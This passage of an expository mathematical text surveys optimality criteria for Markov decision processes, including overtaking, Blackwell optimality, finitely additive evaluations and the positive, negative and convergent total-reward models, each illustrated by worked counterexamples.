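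A second variant of the van shows how that can happen. On the first day the courier must commit to always driving hard or always driving gently, and the gentle contract comes with a signing bonus of 2/3. Without the bonus, hard driving led by 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on. With the bonus, its lead is 1/3, −1/6, 1/12, −1/24 and so on, halving in size and changing sign every day. Neither contract is optimal if an optimal policy must be level or ahead at every sufficiently long horizon, but both are if a shortfall that shrinks to zero is acceptable.

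Other papers look for conditions that exclude such cases. Leizarowitz's *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (1996) derives sufficient conditions and necessary conditions for overtaking optimality when there are finitely many states. A continuous-time chain cannot be periodic, and Zhu and Prieto-Rumeau's *Bias and Overtaking Optimality for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2008) proves that, under suitable assumptions, the bias and overtaking criteria are equivalent in continuous time.

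### Policies that no other overtakes

Like Brock, Flesch and colleagues require less of an optimal policy, but they use a finer comparison. One policy beats another if its expected running total is strictly larger at every sufficiently long horizon, even if the margin shrinks to zero. A policy is sporadically overtaking optimal if no other policy beats it. Compared with each other policy, its expected total must be at least as large at infinitely many horizons, though it may be smaller at all the others. They apply the definition to pure policies and treat randomised ones separately.

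The test can be too easy to pass. In one of their examples, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or make a round trip that earns 1 on the way out and −1 on the way back. The total reward from repeated trips is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Always travelling is never behind and is ahead half of the time. Yet always staying put also counts as optimal, because the two policies are tied at every even horizon. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, who compare probabilities of reaching a target, distinguish such policies with a relation called weak overtaking. One policy weakly overtakes another if it is never behind at long horizons and is ahead at infinitely many.

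Flesch and colleagues show that in a deterministic process, where each action leads to one certain state, every Blackwell-optimal policy passes the sporadic test, so a policy that passes always exists. They subtract the best average from all rewards, so that the best average becomes 0. Any stretch of play that returns to its starting state consists of loops, and a finite process has only finitely many of them. The rewards on every loop of the Blackwell-optimal policy add up to 0. The rewards on each of a rival's loops add up to 0 or to a loss of at least some fixed size d.

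Now suppose a rival stayed strictly ahead at all long horizons. Because the process is finite, the two policies keep returning to the same pair of states, and between two such visits the rival's lead either stays the same or falls by at least d. The lead can fall this way only finitely many times before becoming negative, so it must stay above some positive margin. That lead gives the rival the higher discounted sum when γ is close enough to 1, which contradicts Blackwell optimality.

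### A debt that is better taken later

With random transitions, a lead can halve at every step and never reach zero, so the argument about loops no longer works. Flesch and colleagues give a process with four states in which every policy is beaten by another. It can be read as a loan. At each step the agent can wait, which pays 0, or take an advance of 1, which it can do only once. From the next step on, the lender calls in the debt with probability 1/2 at each step, and the agent repays 1 on the step after the call. After the repayment nothing more happens.

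An agent that has taken the advance has a total of 1 until it repays and a total of 0 afterwards. Its expected total is therefore the probability that it has not yet repaid. If it takes the advance at step n, it cannot repay before step n+2. By the end of step T, the lender has had T − n − 1 chances to call in the debt in time for repayment, so the expected total is

(1/2)^(T−n−1), for every T from n+1 on.

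| Advance taken at | Expected total after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/8 | 1/256 | 1/262,144 |
| Step 2 | 1/4 | 1/128 | 1/131,072 |
| Step 3 | 1/2 | 1/64 | 1/65,536 |
| Step 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/512 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each further step of waiting doubles the expected total at every long horizon, because the lender has had one chance fewer to collect. Taking the advance at step n+1 therefore beats taking it at step n. Never taking it gives a total of 0, which is worse than taking it at any step. Under this test the agent should always wait one more step but must not wait forever. The same is true of the growing prize, but this process has only four states and the advance never grows.

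Choosing the date at random does not give an optimal policy either. Any random date has some step m with positive probability, and moving that probability to step m+1 raises the expected total at all long horizons. There is still no optimal policy if the repayment is 0.99, slightly less than the advance. The expected total then tends to 0.01 for every date, but at each long horizon it is larger for a later date. If the repayment is 1.01, never borrowing is optimal.

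The other criteria do not have this problem. When the repayment is 1, every total tends to 0, so each policy catches up with every other, and average overtaking also ranks them as equal. An advance at the first step has a discounted value of (1−γ)(2+γ)/(2−γ), which is 0.264 at γ = 0.9 and 0.030 at γ = 0.99. Each step of waiting multiplies this value by γ, so borrowing at once is Blackwell-optimal, whereas any later date is better under the sporadic test. The link between these two criteria that holds in deterministic processes fails here.

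A discounted version of the sporadic test has the same weakness. Méder, Flesch and Peeters conjectured in 2012 that, for every discount factor, every process has a policy that no other beats on discounted running totals. In the loan process, some repayment (about 1.36 at γ = 0.9) gives the advance a discounted value of 0. All dates then have the same value over the infinite horizon, but the discounted total up to any long finite horizon is positive and again doubles with each step of waiting. This refutes the conjecture for processes with random transitions, although Flesch and colleagues prove it for deterministic ones.

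### Tossing a coin to hide the date

The guarantee for deterministic processes no longer holds once the agent may randomise. Flesch and colleagues change the loan so that the agent always repays on the next step. A pure policy's total is 1 on the date it borrows and 0 from the next step on, so all pure policies tie at long horizons. Suppose instead that the agent borrows with probability 1/2 at each step until it has done so. Its expected total after T steps is the probability that it borrowed exactly at step T, which is (1/2)^T. This is positive at every horizon, so the randomised policy beats every pure one. Borrowing with probability 0.1 at each step does better, with an expected total of 0.039 after ten steps, compared with 0.001 for probability 1/2.

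There is no best randomised policy either. For any such policy, the agent can take half of the probability of borrowing at some step and spread it over all later steps, which raises the expected total at every later horizon. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues make a similar argument about an agent that wants to reach a target. At each step, the agent can use an ordinary action that succeeds with probability 1/2. It can also use, only once, a special action that succeeds with probability 3/4 but is followed by a step with no chance of success. Two ordinary steps also succeed with probability 3/4, so the special action only brings success forward by a step, much like the one-day loan. Randomising its date is again an advantage, and every policy is overtaken by another.

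In another of their examples, the randomness comes from the transition probabilities, and the agent only chooses when to start. Every pure policy that starts at some step loses to the one that starts a step later. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues call the earlier of these two processes non-generic because it depends on probabilities that match exactly. They prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, some pure stationary policy overtakes every other stationary policy.

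Comparing realised totals instead of expected ones can also leave no policy optimal. Flesch and colleagues consider an agent that can, at each step, either toss a fair coin to gain or lose 1 or sit out. Its expected total is 0 at every horizon under every policy, so all policies tie on expected totals. Suppose instead that one policy beats another if, with probability 1, its realised total eventually becomes and stays larger. An agent that tosses until it is ahead by n, and then stops, reaches n with probability 1, because a fair random walk eventually reaches every whole number. Stopping at n+1 therefore beats stopping at n, and no stopping point is best. However, the agent is certain to reach its target only if the horizon is infinite. An agent that wants to stop at a gain of 1 reaches it within 100 tosses with probability 0.92, and in the remaining cases it is behind by 11.6 on average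 after those tosses.

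## Finite processes where perfect patience picks no policy

In the loan process, borrowing at once was Blackwell-optimal even though no policy passed the sporadic test. Every finite process has a Blackwell-optimal policy if the agent knows the transition probabilities and can see the current state. If either condition fails, there may be no such policy, even in a process with two or three states. One can also score streams by weighting the steps directly instead of using a discount factor. Under some of these weightings, a finite process can have no optimal policy.

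### Probabilities known only within limits

A doctor planning a treatment has only estimates of how the patient's condition will change. Robust decision processes handle this uncertainty by judging each policy on its worst case, as if an opponent picked the probabilities from a permitted set.

The counterexample of Grand-Clément and colleagues has three states. The agent starts in a waiting state that pays 0 and can move to a bad state that pays −1 forever or a safe state that pays 0 forever. The opponent chooses α, the probability of leaving the waiting state at each step, and β, the probability of moving to the bad state. The opponent wants the agent to reach the bad state both soon and almost surely, but β cannot exceed roughly α(1−α). If α is 1/2, at most half of all departures lead to the bad state. If α is 1/10, up to nine in ten do, but the agent waits ten steps on average.

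As γ rises, a long wait hurts the opponent less, so it chooses a smaller α. If the limit on β were exactly α(1−α), the opponent's best choice would be α = √(1−γ)/(1+√(1−γ)), which is 1/3 at γ = 0.75 and 1/11 at γ = 0.99.

The agent has two actions, which place slightly different limits on β. Under action 1 the limit equals α(1−α) at α = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, and between these points it is linear and lies just below that curve. Under action 2 the limit meets the curve at α = 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. At γ = 0.75 the opponent would like to set α to 1/3. Action 2 allows the full harm there and action 1 does not, so action 1 is better. At γ = 8/9 the opponent would like to set α to 1/4, where the reverse holds, so action 2 is better. The table gives each action's worst-case discounted loss, multiplied by 1 − γ to convert it to a loss per step.

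| γ | Opponent's preferred α | Loss under action 1 | Loss under action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.3214 | 0.3333 | 1 |
| 0.889 | 1/4 | 0.5000 | 0.4923 | 2 |
| 0.9375 | 1/5 | 0.5952 | 0.6000 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 1/6 | 0.6667 | 0.6636 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1/11 | 0.8176 | 0.8182 | 1 |

The better action keeps changing as γ approaches 1, because the preferred α passes through every fraction 1/n on its way to 0. Allowing history-dependent or randomised policies does not help. At γ = 0.75, any policy that might ever use action 2 is worse than always using action 1, and at γ = 0.889 the reverse holds. Such pairs of discount factors exist arbitrarily close to 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

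In an ordinary finite process, the discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so the ranking of two policies changes only finitely often. In a robust process, each choice by the opponent gives such a ratio, but the policy's value is the smallest of infinitely many ratios and need not be a ratio of polynomials itself. As γ rises, the worst case moves along the edge of the permitted set, and here the edges of the two sets cross infinitely often.

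A Blackwell-optimal policy exists again when the permitted sets are simpler. If a set has finitely many corners, the worst-case probabilities stop changing once γ is close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove existence for "definable" sets, which a finite formula with polynomials and exponentials can describe. A function of one variable with such a description changes direction only finitely often, so two policies again change order only finitely often. Practitioners usually permit all probabilities within some distance of an estimate, and for the standard measures of distance these sets are definable. The counterexample is therefore unlikely to arise in an application.

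Without this condition, the first section's weaker guarantee still holds: a single stationary policy is near-optimal in Blackwell's sense for every margin. Grand-Clément and colleagues add that the deterministic stationary policies with this property are exactly the average-optimal ones. In the example, both actions qualify because both losses tend to 1 per step. The gap between the two discounted sums also vanishes as γ approaches 1, from about 0.06 at γ = 0.99 to 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, so a very patient agent loses little by choosing either action and keeping to it.

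### One setting for both actions

This guarantee assumes that the opponent's options under one action do not depend on its choice for the other action. If a single choice determines both, the agent may have to randomise, and the criteria can fail even when the permitted set is simple.

Suppose the opponent fixes a probability p and the agent acts once. The first action pays 1 at every step with probability p, and otherwise never pays. The second action pays 1 now and nothing afterwards with probability p, and otherwise nothing now and 1 at every later step. For γ above 1/2, the agent maximizes its worst-case discounted sum by taking the first action with probability 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 0.444 at γ = 0.9 and 0.495 at γ = 0.99. This probability changes with γ, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. As γ approaches 1, these policies approach a fair coin, whose worst-case discounted sum is exactly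 1/2 below the best at every such γ. Any other fixed probability falls further behind as γ approaches 1, so no policy is 1-optimal either.

Average reward can also fail, because an agent may always be able to improve its guarantee by postponing an action. In another example, the agent waits in a state that gives a reward of 0 per step and can hold or leave. Leaving leads with probability p to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise to a bad state that gives 0 forever. Holding leads to the good state with probability 1 − p and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that always holds may wait forever, because the opponent can set p to 1. An agent that plans to leave after n steps of holding reaches the bad state with probability p^n(1−p), which is at most 0.035 for n = 10 and 0.0037 for n = 100. The guaranteed average rises toward 1 as the agent plans to leave later,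 but it is 0 if the agent never leaves.

Sometimes an optimal policy exists, but the agent has to treat the first step differently from the rest. In the Big Match, a game that Gillette introduced in 1957, the agent can stop or go on at each step. Stopping yields 0 forever with probability p and 1 forever otherwise, while going on pays 1 with probability p. Grand-Clément and colleagues have the opponent choose a single p for the whole game. If the agent stops with the same positive probability at every step, the opponent sets p to 1 and the average is 0. If the agent never stops, the opponent sets p to 0 and the average is again 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin on the first step, stops on heads and never stops after tails averages 1/2 whatever p is, and no policy can guarantee more. The discount-optimal policy stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, so its guaranteed average is 0 however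 close γ is to 1.

Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, studies games in which the opponent can react to the agent's actions and the discounting is uncertain, as it is for a government whose members disagree about how much future generations count. He proves that in every finite two-player game with opposed interests, each player has strategies that stay near-optimal when the discounting changes slightly. In the Big Match, these strategies must depend on the history of play, whereas an agent without an opponent needs only the date and the state.

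### A state the agent cannot see

An agent that knows the probabilities may still be unable to observe the state. Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille study this case in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*. After each step the agent receives a signal but sees neither the state nor its reward.

Their example works like a machine with a faulty starter. Each press of the starter earns nothing and starts the machine with probability 1/2. Once started, the machine runs forever. Operating it earns 1 if it is running and 0 if it is not. The agent gets no signals, so it never learns whether the machine has started. If it presses the starter n times and then operates the machine forever, its average reward is 1 − 1/2^n, which is 0.875 for three presses and about 0.999 for ten.

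With discounting, the best number of presses is 3 at γ = 0.9, 6 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. No other kind of policy is Blackwell-optimal either:

- An agent that eventually stops pressing leaves a fixed chance that the machine is off.
- An agent that eventually does nothing but press earns nothing from then on.
- Any other agent at some point operates and then presses. Swapping these two steps delays a reward by one step but makes it more likely, which is an improvement when γ is close enough to 1.

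The agent's belief that the machine is running goes from 0 to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, much as the skill level rose in the wage process. Two hidden states therefore behave like infinitely many visible ones, and the same remedy works. If the agent presses at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and operates at all others, the presses become so rare that the average reward is 1. This single policy is near-optimal in Blackwell's sense for every margin. A deterministic policy based only on the belief cannot be, because operating does not change the belief, so once the agent operates, it operates forever.

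Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille prove that every finite process with partial observation has a near-optimal policy in Blackwell's sense for each margin, and that the same policy is near-optimal for all sufficiently long finite horizons. The Lehrer and Sorin process shows that this is false for some processes with infinitely many states. The proof works for beliefs because two agents with nearly the same belief who follow the same policy earn nearly the same average, so a finite number of sample beliefs can stand in for all the others. Their policy randomises and depends on more than the belief. For an agent that gets no signals, they construct a deterministic policy that depends only on the belief.

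### Weightings that ignore every single step

One can also describe perfect patience directly, as a set of weights on the steps, instead of letting γ approach 1. A perfectly patient agent gives each step weight zero, which is impossible with ordinary weights because they must add up to 1. It is possible with a finitely additive measure, also called a charge, which gives every set of steps a weight between 0 and 1 and the set of all steps weight 1. For any finite number of sets with no steps in common, the weight of the combined set is the sum of their weights. This need not hold for infinitely many sets, so steps that each have weight zero can together have weight 1.

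Long-run frequency is the natural model for such a measure. The odd steps get weight 1/2, the multiples of 4 get 1/4, and any finite set gets 0. Some sets have no long-run frequency, such as the steps at which the earlier stream of blocks gives reward 1. A measure must give these sets a weight too, and more than one choice is consistent with the other weights. The score of a stream is the average of its rewards, each weighted by the measure of the set of steps at which it occurs.

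*Additive valuations of streams of payoffs* (Neyman, 2023) studies scores that satisfy the time value of money principle, which requires one stream to score at least as high as another if its running total never falls below the other's. For weightings that give each individual step zero weight, *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) expresses this principle as a requirement that the weight of any set of steps lie between the lower and upper limits of its frequency. The steps at which the blocks give a payoff of 1 must therefore have a total weight between 1/3 and 2/3.

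By Neyman's theorem, every finite process has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for all such weightings at once, so the agent need not know which one applies. Flesch and colleagues note that any Blackwell-optimal policy has this property. Under a stationary policy the running average converges, so every such weighting gives the policy a score equal to its gain. No policy can score more than the best gain, because in a finite process the upper limit of its running average cannot exceed that gain. The courier's gentle and hard driving both score 2, so these weightings cannot distinguish them.

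### The even-or-odd process

Flesch and colleagues show that the theorem fails without the principle. Their process has three states and no randomness. At every odd step, the agent chooses either a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step ("early") or 0 now and 1 at the next step ("late"). Each such pair of steps contains exactly one reward of 1, so all policies average 1/2, and they are all optimal under any weighting that satisfies Neyman's condition.

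The weighting in the counterexample spreads half of the total weight evenly over the odd steps. The other half is a limit of weightings, the n-th of which is spread evenly over the multiples of 2^n. From the n-th on, these weightings all lie entirely within the multiples of 2^n, so the limit gives those multiples the whole half, for every n. This is consistent because no step is a multiple of every power of 2 and no single step has any weight.

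The agent needs a reward only at the multiples of some large power of 2 to earn the second half. Let σ_n be the policy that chooses "late" just before every multiple of 2^n and "early" at all other odd steps.

| Policy | First eight rewards | Score from odd steps | Score from the other half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁ (always late) | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| σ₂ | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
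| σ₃ | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| σ₁₀ | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.499 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Always early | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under σ_n the agent chooses late at one in 2^(n−1) of the odd steps. This lowers its score by 1/2^n, to 1 − 1/2^n. The value is therefore 1, but these policies converge to always choosing early, which scores only 1/2.

In the wage process and with the hidden machine, the agent could get around this by giving up reward ever more rarely, but that does not work here. If late choices have a long-run frequency of zero, each of the spreads puts zero weight on the even steps gained from them, and so does the limit.

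The proof that no policy scores 1 extends this observation to all policies, including randomised ones. Let W be the set of steps at which the expected reward is above 1/2. A policy with a score of 1 would need W to carry the full weight, in both halves. The expected rewards in each pair add up to 1, so if an even step is in W, the odd step before it is not. There are two cases:

- W contains a positive share of the multiples of 2^n for some n. Then an equally frequent set of odd steps lies outside W, so W does not carry the full weight of the odd half.
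- W contains a zero share of the multiples of 2^n for every n. Then every spread gives W weight zero, and so does the limit, so W carries none of the other half.

The weighting violates Neyman's condition at the multiples of 4, which have frequency 1/4 but weight 1/2. The multiples of 1,024 have the same weight and a frequency below 0.001. The weighting also violates the time value of money principle. The running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2 for always choosing early and 1, 1, 1, 2 for σ₂, and the reward pattern repeats every four steps, so the total for always choosing early is never lower. Yet σ₂ scores 0.75 and always choosing early scores 0.5, because the agent gains by postponing a reward by one step so that it falls on a multiple of 4.

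Under other weightings that break the principle, an optimal policy exists, but no stationary policy is optimal. Suppose half of the weight is on steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and half is on steps 4, 8, 12 and so on. An agent that alternates between early and late scores 1. Every stationary policy scores 1/2, whatever its probability of choosing early.

### Some weight on the near future

The principle is not enough if a weighting gives some weight to single steps and the rest to the infinite future. Flesch and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the job process in which the new job pays 1.5 per step instead of 2, while the old one still pays 1. The score is half the long-run average plus half the discounted average with γ = 1/2, which weights the first three steps by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

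An agent that moves at step n scores 1.25 − 1/2^(n+2), which is 1.125 for moving at once, 1.188 at step 2 and 1.2498 at step 10. Never moving scores 1. Moving at once lowers the discounted average, which is half of the score, from 1 to 0.75, and this loss shrinks with every step of delay. The long-run half is higher if the agent eventually moves, but does not depend on when. Moving one step later is therefore always better, so there is no best step at which to move.

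A finite process always has an optimal policy if all the weight is on single steps, as under ordinary discounting. By Neyman's theorem, it also has one if no single step has any weight. A mixture of these two weightings does not guarantee an optimal policy, even though both are consistent with the time value of money.

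## A reward to be collected, or a fine to be paid, at any time

Undiscounted total reward gives every step a weight of 1, whereas the weightings in the last section divided a total weight of 1 among the steps. Theorists sort processes scored this way into three models. In the positive model no reward is below 0, and in the negative model no reward is above 0. The convergent model allows both signs but requires total expected gains and total expected losses to be finite under every policy. Putting off an action forever can be the worst policy in the positive model and the best in the negative model.

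### A reward that is always there

An agent can collect a reward of 1 once, at any step, and waiting is free. The value is 1 before the agent collects and 0 afterwards. Before collection, the optimality equation is

v = the larger of 1 + 0 (collect) and 0 + v (wait).

With v = 1 the two actions tie, so an agent that always picks a maximising action may wait at every step and earn 0.

A policy is conserving if none of its actions gives up value. In every state that the agent reaches, the reward plus the expected value of the next state must equal the value of the present state. A policy is equalising if the expected value of the agent's state tends to 0 as the steps go by, so that in the end nothing remains to be collected. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, adapts both notions from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's theory of gambling and states that a policy is optimal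 exactly when it is both conserving and equalising. The reason is a piece of bookkeeping that holds for every n:

value at the start = expected reward in the first n steps + expected value given up in those steps + expected value of the state after step n.

As n grows, the reward term tends to the policy's total reward. The policy's shortfall is therefore the value it gives up plus the value it never collects. Neither part can be negative in the limit, so the shortfall is zero only if both are zero.

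Waiting forever is conserving, but it earns nothing, while the optimal value is 1. An agent that may collect at every step can also fall short of this value. Suppose it collects with probability 1/4 at the first step and, if it is still waiting, with probability 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The probability that it is still waiting is 3/4 after one step and 2/3 after two, and it approaches 1/2, so the agent's expected reward is 1/2. An agent that collects with probability 0.001 at every step is certain to collect eventually and earns the full 1.

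Collecting the growing prize at any date gives up some value, so a policy that ever does so is not conserving. Waiting forever is conserving but not equalising, because the prize is never collected. No policy is therefore optimal. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, credits this process to Ralph Strauch, whose work on the negative model appeared in 1966.

### Checking a policy against its own returns

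David Blackwell's 1967 paper on the positive model gives a test that uses only a policy's own returns: the policy is optimal if and only if they satisfy the optimality equation. Collecting at once passes because it returns 1, which is the maximum of 1 and 0 + 1. Waiting forever fails because it returns 0, while the maximum of 1 and 0 + 0 is 1.

Ross gives a short proof. If a policy's returns satisfy the equation, the agent cannot gain by using another policy for one step and then switching back. Repeating the argument shows that the same is true for n steps. The rewards after switching back are at least 0, so the original policy earns at least as much as any other policy earns in n steps, for every n.

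Ross applies the test to a gambler who starts with i dollars, wins each bet with probability p, and wants to reach N dollars before going broke. With a reward of 1 for reaching N, the expected total reward is the probability of success. If p is at least 1/2, timid play, which means betting one dollar at a time, passes the test. Dubins and Savage had shown that for p up to 1/2 it is best to play boldly, staking everything or, if less is needed, just enough to reach N. A gambler with 1 dollar who wants 4 succeeds with probability 0.415 by timid play and 0.36 by bold play if p = 0.6. If p = 0.4, the probabilities are 0.123 for timid play and 0.16 for bold play.

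Ross's gambler has to bet in every round. If the gambler could sit out, doing so would be conserving at every p because it leaves the gambler's fortune unchanged, but a gambler who always sat out would never reach N.

The optimality equation alone does not determine the value. In the process with the reward of 1, the equation is v = max(1, v), which every number from 1 upwards solves. The value is the smallest non-negative solution, which here is 1. Value iteration finds it by computing the best total with one step to go, then with two, and so on. If the initial estimate is 0, the first round gives 1 and later rounds leave it there, but if the initial estimate is 5, every round gives 5. In the positive model, value iteration from 0 always converges to the value, because rewards after the last step of a finite plan can only add to the total.

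### Stakes that double

A conserving policy may earn nothing, but the agent can come close to the optimal value by accepting a small loss. The definition of "close" determines how simple a near-optimal policy can be.

Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, goes through an example of Blackwell's. At level n the agent can cash in, which pays 1 per step for 2^n − 1 steps. It can also gamble, which takes it to level n+1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the process with nothing. If it gambles k times and then cashes in, its expected total is

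(2^(n+k) − 1)/2^k = 2^n − 1/2^k.

The value at level n is therefore 2^n. From level 3, collecting the reward immediately earns 7, while gambling five times before collecting earns 7.97 on average.

A stationary policy fixes one action for each level. If it never cashes in, it earns 0. If it cashes in at level m, an agent that starts there earns 2^m − 1, which is 1 below the value. Every stationary policy therefore falls short of the value by at least 1 from some starting level. An agent that counts its gambles can gamble ten times and then cash in, which falls short by less than 0.001 from every level.

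A stationary policy can be near-optimal everywhere if the agent measures its shortfall as a percentage of the value. For example, gambling below level 7 and cashing in from level 7 upwards earns at least 99.2% of the value from every level. Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, proves that if a positive process has countably many states and a finite value in each of them, then for every ε > 0 some stationary policy earns at least 1 − ε times the value from all states at once. When the value is bounded, this policy is also near-optimal in the ordinary sense.

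For one starting state and bounded rewards, discounting gives a quick argument that some stationary policy is nearly optimal. The discounted value rises to the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1, and for each γ some stationary policy nearly attains the discounted value. Removing the discount cannot lower that policy's total, because no reward is negative. The harder part of Ornstein's proof is to find one stationary policy that is nearly optimal from every state.

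Peerzada also reports the limits of the theorem. Ornstein constructed a process with uncountably many states in which an agent can reach a target from any state with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but every stationary policy has a probability below 1/2 from some state. The theorem does not extend to infinite values either. In some processes, there is a number n such that no stationary policy earns more than n from every state whose value is infinite.

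### A bill that never falls due

Now suppose the agent can pay a fine at any step, and paying at step k costs 1/k. Never paying costs nothing, so it is optimal.

Subtracting 1 from the growing prize at each date gives the bill, since (k−1)/k − 1 = −1/k. In both processes, acting later is always better. Only never acting ranks differently, because its total of 0 is no better than the prize at any date but better than every bill.

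Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, proved the general result that every conserving policy is optimal in the negative model. This follows from the same bookkeeping as before. A conserving policy gives up no value, so its expected reward in the first n steps plus the expected remaining value equals the starting value. The remaining value is never above 0, so the expected reward in the first n steps is at least the starting value for every n, and so is the expected total reward.

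Blackwell's test, however, fails in the negative model. Ross's example amounts to a fine of 1 that can be paid at any date and never changes. Paying at once returns −1, and so does waiting one step and then paying (0 − 1). Because the two tie, paying at once passes the test, even though never paying returns 0. Ross proves that a policy in a finite negative process is optimal if each of its actions is strictly better than every alternative, judged by the policy's own returns. He derives this from discounted problems, where the strict inequalities still hold if γ is close enough to 1 and every policy that passes the test is optimal.

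Strauch's theorem gives an optimal policy only if some action in each state is conserving. Peerzada describes a process of Ornstein's in which the agent has no conserving action. In each round the agent picks a whole number n and loses 1 with probability 1/n, and the process ends after a loss. An agent that always picks 100 will eventually lose, so its expected total is −1, as it is for every stationary policy. An agent that picks 100, then 200, then 400 and so on loses with a total probability of at most 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02. Starting with a larger number can make this probability as small as desired, so the value is 0, but no policy attains it because every choice carries some risk. The percentage standard of the positive model doesn't help here because any percentage of 0 is 0.

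The agent in this process needs to know how many rounds have passed. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, prove that every negative process has a near-optimal policy that depends only on the round number and the present state. The agent gives up at most ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, ε/8 at the third and so on, for a total of at most ε.

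### A fine that every finite plan escapes

Suppose the agent must first choose a whole number n and is fined 1 exactly n steps later. Every choice gives a total reward of −1, so the value is −1. Maitra and Sudderth use a process of this kind to study which policies can be assigned a value using probability theory.

Value iteration converges to 0 instead of −1, because the best total is 0 for every finite number of steps. With one step to go, the agent pays nothing because choosing n takes up the step. With ten steps to go, it can choose n = 10, and the fine falls due just after the end. With more steps to go, it can choose a larger n.

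The error can cost the agent money. Suppose the agent can instead settle at the start by paying 0.5. However large T is, the computation with T steps to go gives −0.5 for settling and 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses. It then pays 1 when it could have paid 0.5.

Value iteration can reach the true value if it continues after the limit. At the limit, the estimates are 0 for the starting state and −1 for every state in which a countdown has begun. One more round compares only estimates of −1, so it gives the starting state its true value. Maitra and Sudderth prove that this procedure always reaches the true value if it continues long enough, past one limit after another. The rounds are numbered with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers beyond infinity. For every countable ordinal, some process with countably many states and actions needs that many rounds. For a process of Blackwell's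 with uncountably many states, no countable number of rounds is enough.

Ross suggests another way to find the value when the costs are bounded and the agent has countably many actions, which is to take the limit of the discounted values as γ approaches 1. The process with the fine is a counterexample. At γ = 0.99, a fine due in 1,000 steps has a weight of 0.00004, and the agent can make the weight arbitrarily small by choosing a larger n. The discounted value is therefore 0 for every γ below 1, so the limit is also 0. Every choice of n is optimal without discounting, but none is optimal once costs are discounted.

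This problem can arise only if some state has infinitely many actions. If every state has finitely many, the maximum of the estimates over actions converges to the maximum of their limits, so the limiting estimates satisfy the optimality equation. The estimates are never below the value, and Maitra and Sudderth show that the value is the largest solution of that equation that is nowhere positive, so the limit must equal the value. An agent that builds up n by deciding at each step whether to add 1 has only two actions at a time, but it can keep adding forever and never pay the fine.

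### Gains and losses together

In the convergent model, value iteration from 0 can fail even in a finite process. In the one-day loan from an earlier section, for example, the agent can borrow 1 once and must repay it on the next step, so the total reward is 0 whatever the agent does. But with any finite number of steps to go, the best plan is to borrow on the last one, so value iteration gives 1 in every round. Value iteration is certain to converge to the value if the total absolute reward after step n goes to zero uniformly over all policies. The loan process doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can always wait until after step n to borrow.

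Policy improvement can make a policy worse. This step of policy iteration replaces an action if another one, followed by the old policy, scores better. If the old policy for the growing prize is to collect immediately at every date, then waiting one step before collecting always scores better, so the improved policy waits forever and earns 0. This cannot happen in a finite positive process with finite values if the algorithm changes an action only for a strict gain.

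In the negative model an improvement step never makes the policy worse, because the new policy's cost over any n steps, plus the nonnegative cost of following the old policy afterwards, is at most the old policy's total cost. But the algorithm can stop too early. With the fixed bill of 1, paying now ties with waiting one step and then paying, so the algorithm may keep the policy of paying at once, even though never paying costs nothing. Both failures can occur in the convergent model, because it includes the growing prize and the fixed bill.

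Hordijk proves that the link between conserving, equalising and optimal policies still holds in the convergent model. He also proves that an optimal stationary policy exists whenever any optimal policy does, and always exists if the process is finite. The agent loses nothing by ruling out actions that give up more than a small share of the value, but a fixed limit on the amount given up does not always work. In his example, which resembles Blackwell's doubling stakes, the value at level n is 2^n and cashing in there pays (1 − 1/n) · 2^n in total. This gives up 2^n/n, which is at least 2 at every level. An agent that refuses to give up more than 1 in a step therefore never cashes in, while one that accepts a loss of 1% of the value can cash in from level 100 on.

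As with average reward in the first section, a process with finitely many states may have no optimal policy if the agent has infinitely many actions. In another of Hordijk's examples, the agent in a waiting state chooses two probabilities, a and b, with b no larger than √a and a + b no larger than 1. With probability a it moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 once, with probability b it moves to a state that gives a reward of 2 once, and otherwise it stays. Its expected total reward is (a + 2b)/(a + b) when a is positive. If the agent sets b to √a, this total is 1.67 for a = 0.25, 1.91 for a = 0.01, and 1.99 for a = 0.0001, and it approaches 2 as a shrinks. But at a = 0 the agent must also set b to 0, so it never leaves the waiting state and its total is 0.

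Hordijk gives conditions that rule this out. Under one of them, the set of available actions is compact (it contains the limits of its sequences), rewards do not jump down in such a limit, and no action, including waiting, has a reward of exactly 0.

The table compares the three models. A "finite process" has finitely many states and actions. The entries assume countably many states and finite values.

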